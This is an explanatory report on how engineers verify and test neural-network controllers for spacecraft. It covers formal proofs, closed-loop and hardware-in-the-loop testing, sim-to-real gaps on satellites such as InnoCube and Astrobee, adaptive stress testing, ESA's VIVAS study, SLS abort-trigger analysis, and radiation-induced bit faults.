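Following every possible path for 40 seconds may not cover a whole docking. Engineers can instead look for a fact about a few steps that applies repeatedly. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) applies this method, called *k*-induction, to a docking network. Because the spacecraft sometimes moves away from the target before approaching it, the researchers checked whether it must get closer at some point within *k* steps, rather than at every step. They divided the possible states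 into regions and used a verifier called Marabou to search each one for a counterexample, trying different values of *k*. A successful proof would show that the spacecraft will eventually move towards its target, but not that it will dock.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes simulations of several spacecraft-docking networks, each on 4,000 random trajectories. Small networks learned to dock reliably, but even large ones did not reliably avoid unsafe behaviour. The spacecraft also often followed spiral paths, which made proof by induction difficult.

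The researchers therefore turned to certificates, which are functions that assign a number to every state. If this number falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the spacecraft docks, and every unsafe state has a higher number than every starting state, the spacecraft must eventually dock without reaching an unsafe state. The verifier has to check only one step from each state, so errors don't build up over a long flight. The difficulty is finding a suitable function and a controller that satisfies it.

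*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes a proof for a neural network that docks a spacecraft in two dimensions. The team worked with researchers at Stanford to investigate direct proof as an alternative to relying on a safety filter in flight. They proved that the spacecraft would eventually dock from anywhere within a bounded region and would never hit its target above a safe speed. The competition results concern a particular network and set of starting conditions, so they don't contradict this proof. The team considered the proof state of the art, but also a sign that current methods are limited to few inputs and commands and fairly simple dynamics.

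### What should an image network satisfy?

Controllers like these receive a few numbers that describe the vehicle's motion. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) calls such networks relatively straightforward to verify. A network that navigates from images has thousands of inputs, and engineers must also find a way to specify its behavior without defining a boulder or a docking port pixel by pixel.

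The usual answer is local robustness. Engineers take one image and require that small changes to its pixels cause only a small change in the answer. For a network that estimates pose, meaning position and orientation, they can write the property like this:

if every pixel changes by at most *ε*, the estimated pose changes by at most *δ*

*Certifying Robustness* applies this kind of property to a system that finds key points on an object and uses them to calculate the object's pose. A proof covers every slightly altered version of the chosen image, far more than any set of tests could. But if the system's answer for the original image is wrong, the proof shows only that the system is consistently wrong. A realistic change can also exceed the limit *ε*. If the Sun moves and a shadow covers part of the object, the pixels there may change by much more.

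*Perception with Guarantees* (2026) points out that formal guarantees of the pose itself, from an image alone, are largely unexplored. It discusses modeling the camera as another neural network to state more useful properties. A tool can then start with a set of possible poses and calculate the images the camera could produce. This leaves six uncertain quantities, three for position and three for orientation, instead of thousands of pixels. The paper's own method covers all six.

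Neither paper proves anything about a spacecraft in flight. The approach looks better suited to docking with a vehicle whose shape engineers know than to landing on an unexplored moon, because they could not yet model the images the camera would capture there.

### Chien's four obstacles

Chien surveyed how past missions used these methods and identified four obstacles to using them more widely. The survey mainly covered hand-written autonomy, but the obstacles apply to neural networks in different ways.

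Engineers first need a precise description of the program, the rules by which it runs and the property to check. Chien notes that producing the last two takes a great deal of work, mainly to make the analysis possible. The descriptions can also contain mistakes, so they need their own verification and validation. A neural network's weights and arithmetic already describe the program exactly. The property is harder to specify, as the image networks show, and verifying a controller also requires a model of the vehicle.

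Space missions are hard to represent formally because they involve many kinds of quantity. A rover's planner may have to account for free space, antenna direction, battery charge and schedules that measure time at different resolutions. Each is a challenge for formal tools, and many applications combine most of them. Chien adds that practical problems are usually bounded, so they don't need the most general forms of logic.

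The boxes and states can multiply until there are too many to search completely. Engineers can still search part of the space for violations. Chien regards this as a more efficient form of testing, because it can cover more cases quickly but can't show that no errors remain. Faster computers help, but the work often grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The last obstacle is expertise. World-class specialists model-checked Curiosity's software. They had to know which details a model could safely omit, as the Ames group did when it reduced 3,000 lines to 500. If modelling effort grew in proportion to program size, modelling the 56,000 lines of Perseverance's planner at the 1997 rate would take one person about 224 weeks, or more than four years. Automatic translation has reduced some of that work. But *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024),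 a report on a driving system, found that verifying a network still required experts in both formal verification and neural networks.

Chien nevertheless considers formal methods essential for future autonomous spacecraft. Testing can't rule out errors, and as autonomous software becomes more complex, the number of test cases explodes and manual review becomes impractical. Formal methods may therefore offer the best chance of reliable autonomy. But complexity also limits formal methods, which have worked best where engineers could isolate a small, critical part, such as a lock table or a controller with four inputs.

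### What a proof leaves open

A proof is only as relevant as its model of the vehicle. Most tools in the competition assume that the network reads the vehicle's state at fixed intervals and holds its command in between. One tool, immrax, assumes that the command changes continuously. On the single-pendulum benchmark, three tools proved in 2026 that the network meets its requirement, while immrax found a violation. Both results can be correct, because they describe different systems. (The results tables record the same disagreement for attitude control, although the accompanying text describes immrax's result there as a successful proof.)

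The docking model makes larger simplifications. It restricts motion to a plane, uses approximate equations, keeps the spacecraft's mass at 12 kilograms and assumes no thruster fails. Engineers would have to add each such fault to the model and try to prove the property again, and the same network might not satisfy the property once the fault is included.

The proof also assumes that the docking network receives the exact position and velocity, which no real sensor can provide. Engineers can include a measurement error in the proof if they know its maximum size. However, Schiaparelli's estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees. A proof that assumed an error of one or two degrees would still have been mathematically correct, but it would not have applied to that landing.

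Engineers also have to check whether the property captures what the mission needs. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) examines a network that lands a simulated rocket. The network has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons. One property requires at least one of two new steering commands to be positive when the rocket tilts by 6 to 20 degrees, isn't rotating back, and has no previous steering command in the negative direction. A network that satisfies this property steers in the required direction, but it may not steer hard enough to keep the rocket upright.

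The docking benchmark has a similar gap. A spacecraft that stayed still relative to its target would satisfy the speed limit for all 40 seconds without docking.

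## Simulation and hardware tests: predicting behaviour and finding failure modes

Engineers use simulations and hardware tests to predict how an AI system will behave in flight and to find out how it fails. A simulation shows what a controller does over a whole manoeuvre, so it would quickly reveal if a spacecraft never reached its destination. Engineers can also replace parts of the simulation with real hardware.

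### Why a recording can't test a controller

The simplest test feeds recorded sensor data to the software and checks the output. Hobbs and colleagues note that traditional spacecraft testing often does this with data recorded from a simulation. Such a test can show that the software runs on the flight computer and sends valid commands. It also suits a network that only labels pictures, because a label doesn't change the next picture. But a controller's commands change what the sensors measure next, and a recording can't reflect those changes.

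Suppose a satellite points 10 degrees away from its target. Once a second, its controller measures the error and commands a turn of the same size to cancel it, but each turn takes effect a second late. The error in degrees then goes:

10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10, 10, …

After one second the controller still measures 10 degrees, so it commands the same turn again. The satellite swings past its target and never settles. If a tester ran this controller on a recording from a gentler controller, in which the error shrinks steadily to zero, every command would match the recorded error and the tester would see nothing wrong.

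A closed-loop test connects the controller to a simulator that carries out each command, moves the simulated spacecraft and returns new measurements. The test can therefore expose delays and mistakes that build up over time.

### From simple simulation to orbit

Hobbs and colleagues recommend a series of closed-loop tests, each more realistic than the one before.

| Step | What is real | What it can reveal |
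|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | The controller's software | Poor training, badly chosen success criteria, rare failures that take many runs to find |
| Detailed simulation | The controller's software | Actuators reaching their limits, unexpected interactions between subsystems |
| Processor in the loop | The flight processor as well | Slow calculations, wrong message formats, bad timing |
| Hardware in the loop | Control electronics, sensors or actuators as well | Faulty connections, parts that behave differently from their models |
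| Physical emulation | A moving mock-up of the vehicle | Effects of real noise, camera problems, trouble when vehicles touch |
| Orbit | The whole spacecraft and its surroundings | Mistaken assumptions that all the ground tests shared |

Simple simulations use textbook equations of motion and are fast enough for training, which can take millions of runs. Detailed simulations use models that engineers have checked against spacecraft data.

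Engineers emulate flight physically by floating a mock-up on a cushion of air or mounting it on a robotic arm that follows a simulated flight. They often scale the distances, so one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space. An arm that misses its position by a centimetre then creates an error of 10 metres in the simulated flight. Such errors test whether the controller can tolerate noise, although laboratory noise may not resemble the noise in space.

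Each step generally costs more than the last, so engineers run fewer tests. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which AI systems have had too little testing to be trusted, and this lack of trust keeps them from being tested more.

### A neural network points a small satellite

Hobbs and colleagues applied these steps to a network trained by reinforcement learning that flew in low Earth orbit on a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. The network had to keep a sensor pointing in a given direction without letting the Sun come within 45 degrees of the sensor's line of sight. It chose the orientations, and the attitude control system turned the satellite to them.

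Before the flight, the team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor-in-the-loop tests and eight hardware-in-the-loop tests. The processor tests revealed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, so the team reduced the rate. These tests also revealed an error in the calculation of the commanded orientations. Replaying recorded data could easily have missed the command-rate problem, because it appears only when the satellite responds to the commands. Hobbs and colleagues do not name any specific error that the hardware tests found.

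In orbit, the network turned the sensor aside as the Sun approached. After about 1,250 seconds, the sensor no longer met the requirement to point within 30 degrees of its assigned direction, but it stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The network was right to put the Sun limit first. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) describes what appears to be the same flight and says the demonstration took place within a single orbit.

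The satellite's measured orientation was usually within 5 degrees of the simulated one. The largest differences came while the satellite was settling after a big turn. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. The close match shows that the simulators modelled the satellite well once engineers knew those conditions, but it does not show that anyone predicted the flight. Hobbs and colleagues accept that tests before a flight can give only trends and expected limits. A stricter check would be to publish those limits in advance and see whether the flight stays within them.

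Eight hardware tests also say little about reliability on their own. Even if all eight were clean and independent, the zero-failure formula would put the failure probability, at 95 percent confidence, only below

1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

or about 31 percent. Thousands of clean simulations would give a much lower figure, but only for the simulated satellite. Confidence in the real one therefore depends on how closely the simulator matches it, and the evidence for that is a few hardware tests and one short flight.

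The network also had an easier job than many deep-space systems would. It received no images, so the team skipped physical emulation. The hardware tests didn't include faulty sensors or actuators, although Hobbs and colleagues say such tests could include them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the network would behave in off-nominal conditions. A lander bound for an unexplored moon would have no equivalent of the orbital test.

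### When the real satellite differs from the simulator

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a controller's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on the real vehicle. It matters for any controller, but especially for one trained by reinforcement learning, because all its training data comes from the simulator. Engineers often vary the simulator's settings randomly during training, hoping that the real vehicle's properties will fall within the range covered.

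*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that controlled InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram German satellite. The network directly commanded the reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by changing speed. During training, the team varied the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent and allowed for errors of up to 25 percent in the correction for the satellite's own magnetism. On 30 October 2025, the network turned the real satellite for the first time.

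The real wheels had faults that the simulator did not include:

- After engineers switched them on, each wheel could ignore commands for up to about 20 seconds, and the delay varied at random.
- At low speeds, a wheel sometimes stopped responding for several seconds.
- The measured speed of one wheel jumped by about 185 revolutions per minute, although the satellite's motion showed that the wheel's real speed had not changed.

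The team left these faults out of the simulator to test whether the network could handle them. In December 2025 the satellite performed the same turn six times, once every two minutes. The simulated satellite held its target to within 1 degree for 82 to 84 seconds of each two-minute period, while the real one did so for 24 to 76 seconds. Once on target, the two were similarly accurate, with a largest error of 0.91 degrees in orbit and 0.79 degrees in simulation.

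Djebko and colleagues judge the controller by its accuracy after it has settled, because disturbances make the turn hard to repeat in orbit. This is reasonable for comparing controllers, but it leaves out the turn, where simulation and flight differ most clearly. A one-minute delay would hardly matter to many satellites but could be serious for a probe that must turn before firing its engine.

The accuracy figures also come from the gyroscopes that guided the controller. InnoCube has no star tracker to check the gyroscopes against, so if they drifted, the satellite could have turned away from its target without the error appearing in the figures.

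### Counting failures

These flights show that trained controllers can work outside the simulator, but engineers also need to know how the controllers fail. Engineers usually begin with Monte Carlo sampling, running many simulations with randomly chosen conditions and counting the failures.

In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) trained three networks to control Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. Each network had to move the robot to a given position and orientation. The researchers tested each network in ten batches of 10,000 random cases, at three levels of variation in the robot's mass. A run succeeded if the robot came within 10 centimetres of the target position and 20 degrees of the target orientation.

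| How the network trained | Success at normal mass | Mass varied by up to 2 kg | Mass varied by up to 9 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full difficulty from the start | 9.8% | 9.7% | 8.9% |
| Gradually harder tasks (flown on the station) | 92.0% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Gradually harder tasks, more mass variation | 95.4% | 94.3% | 92.1% |

With so many cases, these rates are very precise for the simulator, but they don't show why runs failed. The network that later flew failed about 8,000 of its 100,000 runs at normal mass, and Stewart and colleagues don't break these failures down by cause. The failures could all come from one weakness, such as trouble with large rotations, or from a dozen different ones.

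The team next tried the networks in a second simulator, built by NASA, which can show whether a network depends on quirks of the simulator it trained in. The network that had trained at full difficulty from the start missed its target position there too. Engineers then tested the flight network on a real Astrobee floating on air above a granite table, which limited it to three of its six directions of motion and rotation. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, report that the robot drifted sideways, as it had in simulation, but stayed within the accepted limits.

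On 27 May 2025 the network performed eight manoeuvres on the station in about seven minutes. Seven succeeded, but the first attempt to dock failed. When the position error exceeded a set limit, Astrobee automatically switched to its standard controller and held its position. A second attempt worked. Chapin and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of the failure, though they suspect the robot's estimate of its own location was wrong.

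One failure in eight is consistent with the simulated failure rate of 8 percent. At that rate, eight independent manoeuvres would include at least one failure about 49 percent of the time. But the same result is consistent with any true rate from about 0.3 to 53 percent, so the flight is only a weak test of the simulator's figure. Without a known cause, engineers can't tell whether the docking failed in the same way as any of the 8,000 simulated failures or in a new way.

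### Searching for the likeliest failure

Random sampling works well when 8 percent of runs fail, but not when failures are rare. If one run in a million fails, a million random runs still have a 37 percent chance of finding no failure. Evans and Armellin (2026) avoid sampling in *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods*. As in neural-network verification, they calculate limits on the outcome for whole regions of starting states. They do this with polynomials and apply the method to a simulated transfer from Earth to Mars.

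Engineers can also make the simulator look for trouble. In adaptive stress testing, which Lee and Mengshoel (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to aircraft collision avoidance, a second program controls the disturbances in the simulation. It learns by reinforcement learning to make the controller fail, and it earns a higher reward for failures that are more likely to happen. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the goal as:

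maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *sₜ*, *aₜ*), subject to *sₜ* ∈ *E*

Here *s* is the state of the simulation at each step, *a* is the disturbance, and *E* is the set of failures. *P* is the probability of the whole sequence. The search repeats four steps:

1. Load a starting state.
2. Choose a disturbance and advance the simulation by one step.
3. Continue until the controller fails or the run ends.
4. Score the run and adjust how the program chooses disturbances.

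Adaptive stress testing doesn't require engineers to see inside the controller. The disturbance it applies can be a gust of wind or a faulty sensor reading. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) uses changes to camera images.

A small example shows why the probability matters. Suppose a controller fails if three successive sensor errors add up to 6, where each error follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The relative likelihood of three errors is

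exp(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + *x*₃²) / 2)

One error of 6 followed by two of 0 gives e⁻¹⁸, while three errors of 2 give e⁻⁶. The second sequence is therefore about 163,000 times as likely. Testers who try one extreme value at a time would find the first sequence but could miss the second.

The results so far come mainly from aircraft and road vehicles. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested an airliner's route-prediction software while it was still in development. Their search found more failures, and more likely ones, than the methods they compared it with. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that adaptive stress testing and a related method found rare failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where Monte Carlo testing found none. Hobbs and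 colleagues also used adaptive stress testing on their satellite controller but leave the details to a separate paper.

Lee and Mengshoel describe a variant that searches for cases in which one system fails and another does not. This would be useful after retraining, when engineers want to know whether the new network fails anywhere the old one succeeded.

The search can find only failures that the simulator can produce. For example, no search within Schiaparelli's simplified parachute model would have tried the rapid changes in the canopy's area.

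### From single failures to hazards

A search may return hundreds of failures that are versions of the same problem, so engineers need to group them. The truck study used principal component analysis to reduce the long record of disturbances in each failure to a few numbers describing its main patterns. A clustering program then grouped failures with similar numbers, and the researchers converted each group back into a typical sequence of disturbances. They could trace these groups to specific flaws in the truck's perception system. The analysis also identified the moments that most influenced the outcome, so developers know where to start on a repair.

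Engineers then need to know how often each kind of failure would occur. The likeliest path to a failure doesn't answer this, because many less likely paths may lead to the same failure. Importance sampling makes failures common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Suppose a controller fails when a normally distributed sensor error exceeds four standard deviations, which happens in about one run in 31,600. If engineers instead draw errors centred on four, about half the runs fail. They can then estimate the true failure probability from *N* runs:

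estimate = (1/*N*) × sum of *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over the runs that failed

Here *p*(*x*) is the real probability density of the error and *q*(*x*) is the density the engineers used. An error of exactly four counts as about 1/2,981 of a failure. With 1,000 runs, the estimate is typically within about 7 percent of the true value. Ordinary Monte Carlo sampling would need about 7 million runs to be as precise.

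Importance sampling is harder to use on a spacecraft that makes hundreds of decisions in a row. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer say that existing versions don't scale to such problems. Their version adapts the disturbances to the system's current state, and it gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives on four test systems. If the chosen disturbances never trigger one kind of failure, the estimate will be too low but may still look precise. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guaranteed error limits for a finite number of samples.

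The results are most useful when they feed into a hazard analysis, which connects each failure mode to its consequences and to a way of controlling it. The InnoCube team carried out a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, a standard engineering method, and found that a malfunctioning controller could spin the satellite faster than 20 degrees per second, which would strain the antennas, weaken communication and make it harder to keep the solar panels facing the Sun. Switching off fast-spinning wheels could have the same effect. The team therefore limited the speed and torque of the wheels, and retrained the network in the simulator with these limits and a penalty for turning too fast.

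This analysis started from what could harm the satellite, so the limits apply regardless of why the network fails. This is sensible when engineers don't know how a network might fail. But Djebko and colleagues give no probability for any of these failures, while Stewart and colleagues give a failure rate without the causes. A project would need to know both the causes of failures and how likely they are to decide which to fix first.

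### ESA's VIVAS study

The European Space Agency has tried to make the choice of test cases more systematic. Its VIVAS study ran from May 2022 to June 2023 and tested AI components inside a simulated Mars rover. The *VIVAS Executive Summary Report* (2023), by Solenix, which led the work, describes a method that combines model checking with simulation.

Engineers first write a simplified model of the rover and its surroundings. To get a scenario in which the rover meets an unusual object in evening light, for example, they can ask a model checker to prove that this never happens. The checker's counterexample is a sequence of events in which it does. A second program turns this sequence into detailed settings for the rover simulator, and a monitor checks the result. The monitor also checks whether the simulated rover actually met the planned conditions, which gives four possible outcomes:

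| | Planned conditions occurred | Planned conditions did not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Rover met the requirement | Test passed | Gap in test coverage |
| Rover broke the requirement | Problem found | Unexpected problem found |

Without this check, engineers could count a run as a success even though the situation they wanted to test never arose.

ESA's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives results for three uses of AI. In the first, a learned model estimated how long the rover's motor electronics would take to warm up, and the planner used these estimates to schedule activities. The estimates were adequate for collecting samples but too high for driving, especially in good light. The study team suggested retraining the model on longer drives and checking the solar power estimates.

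The second was a small neural network that looked for unusual objects in the rover's pictures. The engineers tested 108 scenarios, covering every combination of two routes, three times of day, six positions and three types of object. The rover detected the object in 60 of them, or 56 percent, although the specification for the network by itself was 80 percent. ESA attributes the difference to uncertainties and inaccuracies that appear only when the network works as part of the rover. The route and the time of day, for instance, affect how an object looks.

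The false-alarm rate was 4 percent (5 of 132 images), better than the specified 16 percent. ESA advises caution about this figure because the rover covered only nine squares of terrain. If the rate were also low on other terrain, engineers could make the network more sensitive, accepting more false alarms in return for more detections.

In the third case, the rover left its route to examine an object and then resumed its plan. It managed this when the objects were fairly close, but ESA recommended further tests of how it would react to false detections.

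These results show that testing a network by itself can overstate how well the whole system will perform. The tests don't measure the sim-to-real gap, because the training images came from the same simulator. A real Martian landscape might lower the detection rate further.

ESA has since begun a broader project with the companies KP Labs and Airbus to develop guidelines and software for validating machine learning in space. It covers detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry, navigating with cameras and observing the Earth. The project is intended to extend ESA's current handbook on machine learning and help establish an industry-wide standard. Its website describes these aims but gives no test results yet.

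## Fault-injection tests: AI with damaged hardware, failed sensors and unfamiliar inputs

In a fault-injection test, engineers deliberately introduce faults, such as a failed sensor, a failed thruster or a corrupted number in memory, to see how the system responds. They also test conventional flight software this way. The fault management of NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), which follows human-written rules, shows how thorough the conventional approach can be.

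### How SLS engineers judge an abort rule

The SLS rocket has more than 30,000 failure modes, but engineers can handle them because many have the same effect. In *Fault Management Metrics*, Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues give the example of a satellite that turns too slowly. The cause could be a stuck thruster valve, debris in a propellant line or a closed isolation valve, but a single check on the turning rate detects them all. When engineers had listed just over 16,000 failure modes for SLS, they grouped them into about 1,300 scenarios and then into slightly more than 100 cases.

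Simulations and laboratory tests show whether an algorithm works, but not whether using it on the rocket does more good than harm. Engineers calculate this for abort triggers, the rules that detect a danger to the crew and recommend an escape.

Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson, in *Application of Fault Management Theory*, explain the method with invented numbers, because NASA does not publish the real ones. Their example is a failure that occurs once in 100,000 flights. Two primary triggers share the job of detecting it, and a backup catches most of what they miss. For every 1,000 such failures, the example works out like this:

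| Trigger | Failures it should detect | Failures it detects | Chance of escape | Crews saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First primary | 800 | 760 | 90% | 684 |
| Second primary | 200 | 190 | 40% | 76 |
| Backup | 50 | 49.5 | 10% | 5 |
| All three | 1,000 | 999.5 | | 765 |

Together, the triggers miss only one failure in 2,000, but 235 of the 1,000 crews still die. Almost all of them die after a correct alarm, because the later triggers leave the capsule too little time to escape. A test that counted only detections would make the system look far safer than it is.

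A false alarm ends a healthy mission and puts the crew at some risk, because the escape itself can go wrong. Lo and colleagues therefore suggest adding triggers one at a time and stopping when a new one would save hardly more crews than the number of missions it would end by mistake. In their example, the backup saves a crew about once in 20 million flights. Unless it had another use, it would be worth having only if it raised false alarms less often than that.

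Taken literally, this rule gives a lost mission the same weight as a lost crew, which many people would reject. Lo and colleagues say the right balance is still debated, since a flight may cost up to a billion dollars. The SLS team evaluated its triggers as a group because adding them one by one would have taken too long, and the value of each would have depended on the order in which they were added.

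The same conflict arises when engineers set a trigger's threshold. Healthy and failing engines can produce some of the same pressure readings, so a stricter threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. A looser threshold often still catches the failure, but later. SLS reduces false alarms by requiring a second measurement to confirm the first and by discarding suspect sensor data. Lo and colleagues still consider the large uncertainties the method's biggest technical limitation, and many of its inputs are engineers' judgements.

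### What a learned component changes

A hand-written rule can check for missing or impossible readings and report an error. A neural network has no such check unless engineers add one, so if a broken sensor sends zeros, the network processes them as measurements and still produces a normal-looking command.

The network's confidence figure may not show that an input is unfamiliar. Many classifiers convert their scores into percentages that add up to 100. If the only categories are "rock" and "sand" and frost covers the camera lens, the classifier still has to divide the 100 percent between rock and sand. Conventional software can also act on bad data, as Schiaparelli's did, but engineers can read the code to see which readings it checks.

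Testing combinations of faults is a further problem. Suppose a spacecraft has ten components, and each can fail in four ways, at three levels of severity and ten times. That makes 1,200 single faults to test, but 648,000 pairs and about 207 million sets of three. Conventional projects don't test them all either. According to *Optimization of Second Fault Detection Thresholds to Maximize Mission Probability of Success*, key SLS systems must keep working after one fault, and the inertial navigation system must also be able to detect a second so that the abort logic can respond.

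For hand-written software, engineers can sometimes rule out an interaction between two faults by showing that separate code handles each. In most neural networks every input can influence every output, so that argument is hard to make. A network that handled each fault correctly alone in training may behave quite differently when both occur together.

### One wrong bit in a network

Radiation can flip a bit in a stored weight, and the damage depends on which bit flips. Computers commonly store a weight as a 32-bit number with a sign, an exponent and a fraction:

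value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − 127)

A weight of 0.5, or 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 126, which is 01111110 in binary. If the first of these bits flips, the exponent becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. One weight that large can dominate the calculation. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) cites earlier work in which single flips in the most significant bits of weights reduced a network's output to nearly random answers.

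Engineers can limit the damage from a flipped bit by storing each weight as an eight-bit whole number from −128 to 127. If each step represents 1/128, the number 64 stands for 0.5, and a single flip can change the weight by at most 1.

| How the computer stores 0.5 | Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | First exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 32 bits | Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
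| 32 bits | Sign | −0.5 |
| 32 bits | Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| 8 bits | First bit | −0.5 |
| 8 bits | Last bit | 0.508 |

Switching to eight bits usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and engineers still have to measure the effect of each bit to learn which ones need the most protection. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) cites a study of 8-bit-style networks in which an error in a more significant bit was often no more damaging than one in a less significant bit, because later steps in the network masked the larger change.

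Ma and Bloom also compare the main protections:

| Protection | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | Three copies of a circuit vote on the result | Over three times the chip area and power |
| Error-correcting code | Extra bits let the memory correct one wrong bit and detect two | Extra storage, and little help when one particle flips several bits |
| Clipping | The program caps values inside the network | Works better for choosing a category than for estimating a quantity |
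| Fault-aware training | The network trains with damaged weights or inputs | Gives no guarantee against other kinds of damage |

Their own method trains the network so that its weights follow a regular pattern. During use, the program looks for weights that break the pattern and estimates their correct values from the undamaged ones. On six tasks that involved estimating a quantity, this let the network run longer before engineers had to reload a clean copy of the weights. If they could accept a 5 percent increase in error, the interval was 2.04 times as long, compared with 1.62 times for an error-correcting code. If they could accept a 50 percent increase, the figures were 1.96 and 1.07.

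These results come from simulation and depend on how many bits each particle flips. Ma and Bloom assumed that a third of strikes would flip two or more neighbouring bits, with an average of 2.65 bits across all strikes. On those figures, multi-bit strikes cause about three quarters of all flipped bits, which probably explains much of why the code performed poorly. The simulation damaged only stored weights and biases, not activations, which are the values that pass between neurons during a calculation.

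*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) uses a simulation that flips bits inside the circuits of an 8-bit accelerator, a chip that speeds up neural networks. Researchers can follow each simulated error through the calculation, which they can't easily do when a real particle strikes a chip.

### Thirty-nine birds in a row

Particle beams test the whole computer without relying on a predefined list of faults. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) fired protons at an unprotected commercial board while it repeatedly classified ten small photographs. They logged the board's answers in blocks of 100 and reloaded the machine-learning accelerator after each block.

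The program stopped seven times. Restarting it was enough in two cases, four required a reboot or board reset, and one required turning the power off and on. An ordinary watchdog timer can detect such failures.

Twice, however, the board kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it was right 61 times and then answered "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten photographs it was classifying showed a bird. The answers arrived at normal speed, and nothing unusual appeared in the system log, the power readings or a memory test, which covered only 0.5 percent of the memory. The errors lasted about 0.9 seconds, long enough for a lander to make many steering decisions, and stopped only because the scheduled reload was due.

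The interruptions averaged one for every 6 billion protons per square centimetre. The rate of wrong answers is much less certain, because the team saw only two episodes, which is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2 per experiment. The team also had records of the answers for only 62 of the 92 blocks, so it may have missed some episodes. Engineers can't apply either rate directly to a mission, because deep space exposes a computer to a different mix of particles and energies.

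All nine events occurred under a wide beam that covered the memory chip and other parts of the board, and none occurred under a narrower beam aimed at the processor. Errors in the memory could explain this difference, but so could the radiation that the board had already absorbed, because the team used the narrow beam first.

*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports a similar problem with larger AI chips under a 67 MeV proton beam. Error-correcting codes detected errors in the main memory that they could not correct, and halted the test. Errors in the logic and on-chip memory produced wrong results without any alarm. These silent errors made up most of the chip's temporary faults.

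Beam tests and simulated faults can support each other. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes a neutron irradiation test of a spiking network, whose neurons communicate in pulses. The researchers read the memory at intervals during irradiation to count the flipped bits, then used the measured rate to decide how many bits to flip in simulation.

Memon and colleagues recommend checking the program's answers as well as whether it is running. One simple check would be to insert a picture with a known answer every so often. That would have exposed the run of birds, but it would miss an error that affects only certain pictures.

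### Faulty sensors and lost wheels

A neural network could easily pass a test that adds random noise to a sensor's readings but fail one that adds a constant bias. Suppose a controller works out a satellite's orientation by adding up gyroscope readings taken once a second. If each reading has a random error of typically 0.01 degrees per second, the errors largely cancel, and after an hour the orientation is typically wrong by 0.6 degrees. If every reading is too high by 0.01 degrees per second, the orientation is wrong by 36 degrees after an hour.

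Delays make the controller respond to a situation that has already changed. For a conventional controller, engineers calculate stability margins, which measure how much stronger or later its response can become before the vehicle goes out of control. Experts from NASA, ESA and several European institutes warn in the Inter-Agency GNC V&V Working Group's *Looking to the Future* (2024) that the usual margins don't hold for systems that adapt in use, and that no standard measure has replaced them. Engineers can still increase the delay in simulation until the controller fails, but the result applies only to the manoeuvres they tried, whereas a stability margin for a simple linear controller applies to all manoeuvres.

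Some of the evidence on broken actuators comes from real failures. InnoCube's learned controller still reached its target, though more slowly than in simulation, when its wheels failed to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds before starting to work.

Link, a commercial spacecraft launched in July 2026 to raise the orbit of NASA's Swift telescope, permanently lost two of its three reaction wheels within weeks. Foust (2026) reports in *Learning from a satellite servicing mission's failure* that engineers stabilised Link with its thrusters. In August, NASA and the company behind Link still abandoned the attempt to raise Swift's orbit, because they no longer thought Link could attach itself to the telescope. A fault test for a learned controller should therefore record separately whether the vehicle stays safe and whether it can still do its job.

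Link also shows why testing one fault at a time is not enough. If each wheel had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, two or more of the three would fail on about one mission in 3,400. But identical wheels can share a defect, which makes a double failure much more likely.

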